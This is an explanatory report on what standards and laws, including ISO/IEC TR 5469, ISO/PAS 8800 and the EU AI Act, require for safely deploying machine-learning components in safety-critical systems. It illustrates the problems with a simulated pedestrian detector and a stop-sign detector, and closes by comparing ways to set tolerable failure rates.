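# What a Standard for Safely Deploying Machine Learning in High-Risk Settings Would Need to Specify

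## Why do ordinary safety standards not fit learned components?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, railway signals and nuclear plant shutdown systems. Engineers have become very good at building such systems. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

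Much of that record rests on written standards, which specify the analyses and tests builders must do, the records they must keep, and how much of each a given danger requires. The main standards were developed for hardware that wears out and software that programmers write line by line. More recently, engineers have begun to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most of these are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with a very large number of numerical settings, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nearly every step in the standards depends on someone having written down the rule a component follows, which nobody does for a neural network.

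The pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, illustrates the difficulty. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the detector and published its complete safety paperwork in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When SMIRK's radar picks up an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If the network detects a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power.

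### The conventional process

The work begins with hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as failing to brake for a person in the road. Borg and colleagues settled on two hazards in a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking.

The next step is risk assessment, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Car engineers also consider controllability, meaning the driver's chance of averting the harm. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking, where the car brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, as somewhat less severe but hardly controllable. A detector tuned only to avoid missing pedestrians would therefore also be dangerous, because it would cause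 more ghost braking.

Engineers then decide how to reduce each risk to a level that society tolerates in that setting. The National Academies committee defines safety as risk below that level, so a safe system still carries some risk. The engineers set out what the system must do to get there as safety requirements. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From it the team derived requirements for the detector. It must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar measures a time to collision under four seconds, which at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h means a distance of about 78 metres. It must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of half-second bursts of five images, it must miss no pedestrian in more than one image.

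Engineers then design and build the system, and check it. In verification, they check that they built what the requirements describe. In validation, they check that the requirements described the right thing. A braking system could meet every figure above and still fail validation if four seconds turned out to be too late. After release, the operator maintains and monitors the system. The developer keeps records throughout, and in many industries these go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers usually call it a "safety case" when the claim is about safety. SMIRK's assurance case needed 34 separate documents, data sets and other items of evidence for a single component.

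Engineers draw this process as a V. They move down the left arm from system requirements to requirements for each part, then to detailed design. At the bottom, they write the code and build the hardware. They then move up the right arm, testing each part, then the parts together, then the whole system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. An error costs far less to fix at the requirements stage than after testing, which is one reason the V is popular. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, adds that supply chains depend on it, since different firms build to precise specifications at different stages. The V works as long as the requirements at one level determine what the level below must do.

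Each step takes more effort when a failure would be worse, because more serious harms must be rarer to keep risk the same. Engineers can often make hardware failures rarer by adding spares. Software fails because of mistakes in writing it rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so the standards call for more careful development instead, with more review, more independence between builders and checkers, and more thorough tests. An assurance level is a grade of this rigour. Industrial standards have four "safety integrity levels", each with its own numerical failure target; the National Academies committee suggests traffic lights as a candidate for level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls for level 4. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, runs from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it would be catastrophic.

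All of this holds only within the operating domain, the conditions the engineers had in mind. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small. It covers single-lane rural roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Specification, traceability and coverage

Requirements are supposed to grow more detailed on the way down the left arm of the V, but nobody can write a requirement for the pedestrian detector that defines, in terms of pixels, what a pedestrian looks like. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a keynote by leaders of the aviation industry's committee on AI standards, uses pedestrian detection as its example of a task that is hard to specify. Developers collect images, mark the pedestrians in them, and leave the rest to the training algorithm. The National Academies committee concludes that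 the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, because no one can photograph every person in every light against every background. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an image lying between two training images will get a response lying between theirs.

If the data are the specification, no one can call the data wrong, because there is nothing else to check them against. A set of images with no wheelchair users would be a correct specification of a detector that ignores wheelchair users. Somebody therefore has to state, independently of the data, what the detector is for.

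Written specifications fail too. Shaw retells an old case from a chemical plant, where the software was required to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant software values such as the catalyst valve setting. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the computer left it open and the reactor overheated. The engineers could trace this failure to two ambiguous words and rewrite them, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no such phrase to correct.

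Traceability runs into the same problem. DO-178C requires links in both directions between requirements and code, to show that the program implements every requirement and contains nothing else. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that developers can then justify each line of code by the requirement it implements. In a neural network, the code is generic multiplication and addition that looks much the same whatever the network's task. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, regard it as practically impossible to match weights to particular functions. Treating the weights as configuration data, a category in DO-178C, would require developers to verify all the behaviour that the data produce. Dmitriev and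 colleagues consider this practical for small tables but impossible for large networks.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests exercised, loses its value for a related reason. Developers measure it after testing the program against its requirements. If no test entered a brake controller's branch for reversing, they will see the gap and must either find the missing requirement or remove the branch. A neural network has hardly any branches, and every image goes through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage. A photograph of an empty road could therefore satisfy the measure without showing whether the network detects children.

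These gaps matter more at some assurance levels than at others. Dmitriev and colleagues went through DO-178C objective by objective and concluded that a network can meet everything required at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure affects safety. Their method is to train the network before the software process starts, freeze it, and give it to programmers as a low-level requirement to implement. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers do not have to show where this one came from. This is a fair reading of the standard and useful for minor functions, but it does not make the weights traceable, and the objectives for low-level requirements apply from Level C upwards.

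*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues instead that the aviation standard assumes deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and that neural networks are not deterministic. This is true of language models that choose words by sampling, but a detector with frozen weights gives the same answer to the same image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The problem on the road is that the detector almost never receives the same image twice.

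SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, run a joint committee on AI with more than 500 engineers and researchers. In spring 2021 the committee published a Statement of Concerns, which SAE International issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) and EUROCAE as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). The committee compared the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems with the way developers build learned components. According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that those standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry needs new means of compliance, meaning new accepted ways of showing a regulator that a design meets the rules.

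Gabreau and colleagues had set out the committee's list of open problems a few months before. Besides specification and the link from requirements to code, they named the completeness and representativeness of data sets, robustness to small changes in the input or the training set, the detection of unintended behaviour, and proof that an explanation of a network's output is correct. Dmitriev and colleagues note that the Statement gives no detail on the individual objectives of the existing standards, which is where an applicant for certification has to start. In 2021 the committee planned to publish the first issue of a new standard to address these gaps in 2022, but by June 2026 the target was December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, had already worked out a W-shaped version of the V for learned components with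 the company Daedalean in 2020.

### Errors without a fault

Traditional functional safety mostly addresses things that break. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, covers hazards from malfunction. But a detector can overlook a man in a grey coat on a grey road while the camera and chip work and the code does exactly what the programmers wrote, so nothing has malfunctioned. Car makers needed a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise while everything operates as intended.

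Training routinely produces such errors. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the training images, but it rarely reaches zero. Even a network with no errors on those images may make errors on new ones. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the 99.9999999% that safety engineers commonly expect, and judges that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is rough, because accuracy on ImageNet counts mistakes per photograph, while safety targets often count dangerous failures per hour, and a single wrong answer about a single frame need not hurt anyone. The accuracy figure also comes from a 2019 publication. But the error rates differ by seven or eight powers of ten, and neither a change of units nor a few years of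 better classifiers comes near to closing that gap.

Where a detector's errors fall matters as much as how many it makes. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss 7% of pedestrians. If one pedestrian in twenty is pushing a pram, a detector could miss every one of them and 1% of everybody else and still pass, with an overall miss rate just under 6%. Borg and colleagues also required the detector to work whatever a pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose, but they set no error rates for those requirements. Training tends to concentrate errors in rare cases like these, because a small gain on common cases can outweigh a large loss on rare ones in the average. Networks also learn shortcuts. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

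An average also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a component and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data never covered part of the operating domain, as when a network trained on clean stop signs in good light has to read signs in bad weather. It can also come from simulation. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic images particularly limited the value of their negative examples, the objects that are not pedestrians. The mix of cases can change too. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, where patients who were rare in the training data are common. Moving a pedestrian detector from a business district to a street with a primary school would also change the mix.

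### The National Academies' findings

The committee gathered these problems into eight findings about engineering with learned components.

| Finding | What the committee concluded | What it means for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 3-1 | Learned components have significant error rates, partly from incomplete sensing and partly from their statistical nature | A van hides one child from the camera; the network fails to recognise another in plain view |
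| 3-2 | Decisions based on their outputs involve uncertainty, which the system must hedge against or reduce | The car slows while an object ahead remains unidentified |
| 3-3 | Many systems will meet novelty and need an "outer loop" of detection, data collection and retraining | Images of a new kind of scooter go into the next training set |
| 3-4 | Developers must specify these components by the amount of data and the dimensions along which the data vary | The specification lists heights, clothing, distances and light levels |
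| 3-5 | Components must report their uncertainty in calibrated form | Of the objects that the detector labels pedestrians with 90% confidence, nine in ten are |
| 3-6 | Developers must test for spurious correlations | Testers swap the background and check that the answer stays the same |
| 3-7 | Validity rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment | No one can confirm that the training images varied in every way that matters |
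| 3-8 | Current components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance | A good average at noon does not excuse a poor result at dusk |

These are an expert committee's judgements on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, made without new experiments. In Finding 3-8, the most far-reaching, the committee calls for learned components to be redesigned so that they hold verified levels of accuracy throughout the operating domain. Elsewhere in the study, it relies on the system around the component, where radar, lidar or fault detection can compensate for a camera network that will never be perfect. The two positions are compatible if "verified" means that the error rate is known for each kind of situation, not that it is tiny everywhere. Designers can compensate for a weakness, such as poor accuracy at dusk, if someone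 has measured it.

The committee recommends that developers divide the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough data to reach it, weighing the cost of more data against the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the design. A separate team would write its own data requirements and run the verification. This position is milder than that of the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who, Shaw reports, thinks the V-model depends on rigorous checks at every stage and cannot work with a component that offers only probabilities. The committee keeps the V-model but changes what engineers do in each part of it. It regards the most important obstacle as the divide between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, who have different methods, standards and cultures and seldom talk to each other.

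Scenarios would expose the pram problem if the catalogue included prams. The error rate within each scenario is still an average, and Finding 3-7 applies to the catalogue as well as the data, since both contain only the kinds of variation their makers foresaw. Independent teams are less likely to all overlook the same thing, but their agreement cannot prove that nothing is missing.

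## What do current standards and laws already require?

Standards bodies and legislators have begun to fill these gaps, and a company that wants to sell a machine with a learned component can now consult half a dozen documents, which differ greatly in authority. A law binds everyone who sells in its territory, while a standard binds only those who adopt it, unless a law, a regulator or a customer makes it compulsory. Standards bodies also issue less authoritative documents while a subject is still developing. A technical specification or a publicly available specification can contain requirements but has less agreement behind it than a full standard, and a technical report contains only information.

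The documents also differ in whether they set process or result requirements. A process requirement is something developers must do, such as analyse hazards or keep test data separate from training data, while a result requirement is something the product must achieve, such as detecting 99 of every 100 stop signs. Almost everything standards bodies have written so far for learned components concerns process.

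### TR 5469 and its successor

In January 2024, ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, issued a technical report for every industry that uses electronic safety systems. The report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

The report covers three uses of AI around a safety function, which brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. AI can perform the safety function itself, as when a neural network detects a hand near a saw and stops the blade. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls, as when a light barrier cuts the power to a robot arm. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions.

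The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, describes how developers can classify a component, starting with a usage level based on how closely the AI is involved in safety.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A pedestrian detector that triggers the brakes |
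| A2 | Runs in a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically | A network that diagnoses worn sensors |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes code for an automatic shutdown |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that writes code for a warning display |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety function must act |
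| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | An energy-saving program on an isolated computer |

Developers then assign a technology class. Class I covers technology for which existing functional safety standards are enough. Class II technology needs methods beyond those standards to reduce the risk sufficiently, and developers can identify them. For Class III technology, nobody knows such methods. One component can span several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network can belong to Class I, while the trained model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

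At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At every other level, a Class II component needs what TR 5469 calls an "appropriate set of requirements", and a Class III component has no accepted route. The pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, would be at level A1. Whether it belongs to Class II or III depends on whether someone can find methods that make it safe enough, which is the question its developers were trying to answer.

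TR 5469 describes how developers can assemble the requirements, but they must supply every number themselves. They split the work into gathering data, learning a model from the data, and producing outputs. For each stage, they choose desirable properties, then methods for achieving them, then acceptance criteria, such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. Finally, they argue that these criteria agree with a general principle of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

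Since level D is so much easier, a lot depends on who assigns it. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a closed room, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and another forecasts how the gas will spread. A separate emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic and triggers when the gas is concentrated enough to burn. Because the shutdown does not depend on the forecast, Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D.

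However, the forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, and the forecast appears to be one. The shutdown would still work if the forecast were wrong, but operators who trusted a reassuring forecast might wait longer before acting, and the shutdown would then be needed more often. The developers also trained and tested on gas releases in an open-ended rectangular channel, because they knew of no publicly available data from the relevant room on a ship.

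Flehmig and colleagues found no existing standard on the subject in October 2026. They listed TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a committee draft, which can still change a good deal. The technical specification has three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the voting and comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

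The scope keeps TR 5469's three uses, so the main change is that the series will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only provides information. BSI reports that AI experts and functional safety experts are writing the series together. This is a sensible response to the divide between the two groups, which the National Academies committee regarded as the most important obstacle. The published scopes list terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, but no performance levels.

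### Road vehicles and the stop-sign example

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification for AI in road vehicles, covers day-to-day development work in more detail. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), produced for BSI, applies the specification to a network that finds stop signs in camera images.

The lifecycle begins with the whole car. Engineers use existing vehicle safety standards to decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They use that limit and the number of signs on a typical route to calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, they also calculate how many frames need a correct detection for the car to stop in time, given its speed and brakes. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins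 gives no figure for acceptable misses per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is enough.

False detections are also dangerous, as with SMIRK's ghost braking. Where there is no sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this requirement permits false detections in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that at least 99% of such frames should have no false detections. Even then, a camera taking 30 frames a second could report a false sign about every three seconds, so the rest of the car must filter out isolated detections. A third requirement is to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

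Developers then translate these requirements into measures that suit a neural network. Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real signs found, the share of detections that are real, and how well the predicted box around a sign overlaps the true one. A network that found 92% of signs and made no false detections would score about 0.92 and pass, although it would miss more signs than the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold against all three original requirements. The network must also keep its score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

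The data requirements follow from these. Each image must represent what the car's own camera will see, show signs found on British roads, and have accurate bounding boxes. The data set must contain equal numbers of each sign and cover every viable combination of conditions. The example data set has about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes. Developers delete the signs that Britain does not use, but the set still lacks British signs that don't appear on German roads. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the numbers, and add synthetic images if too few show heavy rain. The listed conditions allow up to 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Covering every combination once for each of the 43 classes would take more than 74,000 images.

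In the example, developers start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, train many candidates, and choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then build a separate verification data set, with extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The chosen network's score stays at 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. Someone still has to show how that level of haze compares with the thickest fog in the operating domain.

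After verification, developers check the network in the complete vehicle. They must report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the wider system, which can then add protection, and they collect the evidence into a safety argument. ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for every test case but lets the developer set their values. The figures of 95%, 1.2 metres and 0.90 come from Hawkins's example.

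### Medical devices and railways

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), also known as ISO/TS 24971-2, gives 32 pages of guidance on applying ISO 14971, the medical sector's existing risk management standard, to devices that use machine learning. It excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it covers a network that marks tumours on scans but not a language model that drafts the radiologist's report. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the new guidance cannot change that. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for changing machine learning devices after approval.

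The railway sector has been more cautious. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, opened for comment in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June and publication due in April 2027. It introduces no new technical requirements and states that standards for verifying machine learning in safety-critical settings are too immature to justify looser rules.

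The revised draft acknowledges the problems with traceability and coverage. If a learned function needs a particular safety integrity level, the code for the model and its training algorithm must follow the standard. This is conventional software, which engineers know how to check. The draft describes verification and validation of machine learning itself as a developing field. Much of the new guidance concerns AI tools that help programmers write code or tests. Developers who use these tools should record the versions of any models that change.

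### The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system falls into this category if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside safety assessment. The category also includes the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

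Providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system, manage risks, govern their data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety components are assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Its assessors can examine the data and the model, ask for more evidence and, if necessary, require retraining.

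These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Retraining can change a network's behaviour while its architecture stays the same, so a provider that retrains its model could lose this exemption if authorities treat retraining as a significant change of design.

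The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and functions that serve only user assistance, convenience or efficiency do not count as safety functions. A company could therefore try to avoid the definition by describing the hydrogen forecaster as user assistance, but the forecaster would still qualify if its failure or malfunction would create such a danger.

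The AI Act applies only indirectly to many of the most dangerous products. Cars, trains and aircraft fall under Section B of its Annex I, so their own laws govern them, and regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules. Medical devices remain in Section A, where the Act applies alongside the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

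The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" by examining a sample and its documentation, examining each unit, or assessing the manufacturer's quality system. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither this regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a network with frozen weights no longer evolves, which would exempt most current safety components from this requirement.

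The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the requirements in the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, so machine makers could work without them for about eighteen months. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full during this time, and that the change's practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A manufacturer of, say, a vision system that detects people near a machine should benefit by needing one assessment instead of two.

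Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that their main effect was delay. This is fair for the uses in Annex III, where the delay is the main change, but machinery makers must now follow a different law.

### How standards give legal duties technical content

Engineers cannot test for "appropriate" accuracy, so European law uses harmonised standards to turn such duties into requirements they can test. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a technical standard for a legal duty, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the corresponding duty. A company may choose another method, but must itself prove that the method is good enough.

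The standards for the AI Act are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason for the Omnibus. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Machine makers may rely on the AI Act's standards until they have their own, but the only one available so far covers how the organisation manages quality.

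| Document | Scope | Legal force | Techniques covered | Numerical performance targets for learned components | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Electronic safety systems in all sectors | None; information only | All AI, mainly machine learning | No | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Same as TR 5469 | Voluntary | All AI, with detail on machine learning | None in the announced scope | Committee draft |
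| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Voluntary | AI, including machine learning | No; developers set them | Published |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Medical devices | Voluntary guidance | Machine learning, except language models and generative AI | No; manufacturers set risk criteria | Published 2026 |
| EN 50716 amendment | Railway software | Guidance within a voluntary standard | Machine learning; AI tools, including generative AI | No | Draft; due April 2027 |
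| AI Act | High-risk uses and products in the EU | Binding | All AI systems | No; "appropriate" accuracy | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU | Binding | Machine-learning safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" | No | Applies from January 2027; AI additions due by August 2028 |

The laws require results but state them in words rather than numbers. The technical documents that should make those requirements measurable mostly prescribe activities instead, so the manufacturer chooses the number and an assessor decides whether to accept it. If Hawkins had required detection in 70% of frames, the developers could have followed the same steps and produced the same kinds of record. The only safeguard against that threshold would have been the assessor's judgement of its justification. Locherer and colleagues find that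 notified bodies still lack accepted, systematic methods for making this judgement, and they cite earlier warnings of a possible shortage of qualified bodies.

There is a good reason to leave numbers out, because a single figure for all detectors would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Detecting a sign in 95% of frames may be ample for a slow shuttle with a fast camera but far too little for a lorry on a main road. A standard could instead set the tolerable rate of harm for a type of vehicle and require developers to show, step by step, how the component's figure follows from it. ISO/PAS 8800 already requires developers to justify that the component's requirements are sufficient, but it doesn't provide an agreed rate of harm from which to calculate them.

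### One standard or many?

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electronic systems. *AI at work* (2021) traces the machinery standards IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 and the process industry's IEC 61511 back to it. TS 22440 could likewise become the basis for sector standards on learned components, or each sector could write its own rules.

One argument for a common standard is that learned components have the same weaknesses in every sector. A network can rely on a misleading background whether it is used in a hospital or on a road. A supplier that sells the same person detector to makers of forklifts, tractors and cars would otherwise have to prepare different evidence for each. Small sectors may never write a standard of their own. Flehmig and colleagues found no dedicated maritime standard even for the basic design of hydrogen refuelling installations, so they used TR 5469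 for the AI. Car developers already draw on common documents, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC publications on bias, robustness and AI lifecycles among those relevant to them. A shared vocabulary would also help, since TR 5469 defines risk both as the probability and severity of harm and as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

The case for sector standards rests on differences between sectors that lie outside the neural network. A train can usually stop when its detector fails, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A vision system beside a factory machine watches one small area, while one in a car has to handle whatever enters the road. Sectors also have their own regulators, accident records and views on how much risk is tolerable. Aviation authorities are developing their own approach with the SAE and EUROCAE committee, and makers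 of self-driving cars have UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases. European legislators cited the specific nature of machinery and the cost of overlapping rules when they changed the AI Act so that it no longer applies directly to machinery.

A two-layer standard would address most of the concerns on both sides. The common layer would define terms, types of evidence and rules for keeping test data independent, and each sector would set its operating conditions and tolerable failure rates. The Omnibus arrangement for machinery resembles this, since it requires protection consistent with the AI Act and lets manufacturers use the Act's standards. But the sector documents ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 24971-2 are already in use, while TS 22440, the common layer, is still a draft. If its final text classifies components or evidence differently, a supplier who has followed a sector document may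 have to redo some of the work.

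## How should a tolerable failure rate be set?

Current standards leave the tolerable rate of harm open, so a regulator or manufacturer has to choose one, say one death in ten million hours of driving. Engineers divide that allowance among the hazards that could cause a death, then divide each hazard's share among the components whose errors could lead to it, which gives a tolerable failure rate for each component. Most of this is arithmetic, but the starting figure is a judgement about the risks people should have to bear, and regulators make that judgement in different ways.

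### Four acceptance criteria

British law requires companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, for sites with major accident hazards, divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and in between. A company may run a risk in the middle region only if it keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For a member of the public, a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is usually unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is usually broadly acceptable.

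The best argument for ALARP is that it makes a company keep reducing risk where reasonably practicable, even after it has met a target. If a cheap infrared camera would let a car detect pedestrians at night, the maker must fit one even if the car already kills fewer people than human drivers do. ALARP is hard to apply to learned components because it is difficult to know what counts as reasonable. Companies usually point to recognised good practice, but *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, finds no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI.

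The French GAMAB criterion (from the words for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. People already live with the risk of the old system, so regulators can take the limit from accident records. The French transport directorate DGITM (2022) has compiled reference accident rates for separate vehicle types and services, which lets a regulator compare a driverless shuttle with city buses rather than with all traffic. The choice of records can decide whether a system passes. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, warned that decades-old national data would be a poor basis for judging automated parking. It is also unclear what an automated car replaces. According to a University of York article, one could call it a fundamentally new technology, in which case there is no old system to compare it with.

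GAMAB accepts a new system that is only as safe as the existing one, whereas a German ethics commission decided in 2017 that automated driving must be expected to cause less harm than human driving. This stricter requirement is called a positive risk balance, and the argument for it is that people die with every year of delay. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a well-known report that popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

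A 10% difference is hard to establish because the human baseline varies so much. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A company that tests on easy roads and compares itself with the state average could appear much safer than human drivers without being any safer. Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which automatic emergency braking makes a new car much safer and the self-driving software makes it somewhat less safe. The car is still safer than the older cars around it, so comparing it with the average car hides the harm done by the software. A fair comparison would use human drivers in equally well-equipped cars on the same roads.

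The United States and the European Union use a fourth criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. So does the first global regulation for driverless cars, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that the regulation also requires the cars to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The absence of unreasonable risk can cover dangers that an average leaves out. For example, a car that regularly ignores stop signs would pose an unreasonable risk even if its crash rate were low.

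A standard of "no unreasonable risk" is weak because "unreasonable" has no agreed value. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo breaks the idea into twelve criteria. They include predicted collision rates at each level of severity, performance against a model of an alert human driver, compliance with traffic rules, and how often the car gets stranded. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, and they want industry and regulators to agree on what to measure before agreeing on minimum values.

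A footnote in the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This is close to the rate for human drivers. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. At an average of 30 miles per hour, these rates come to about 4 and 1.6 deaths per ten million hours.

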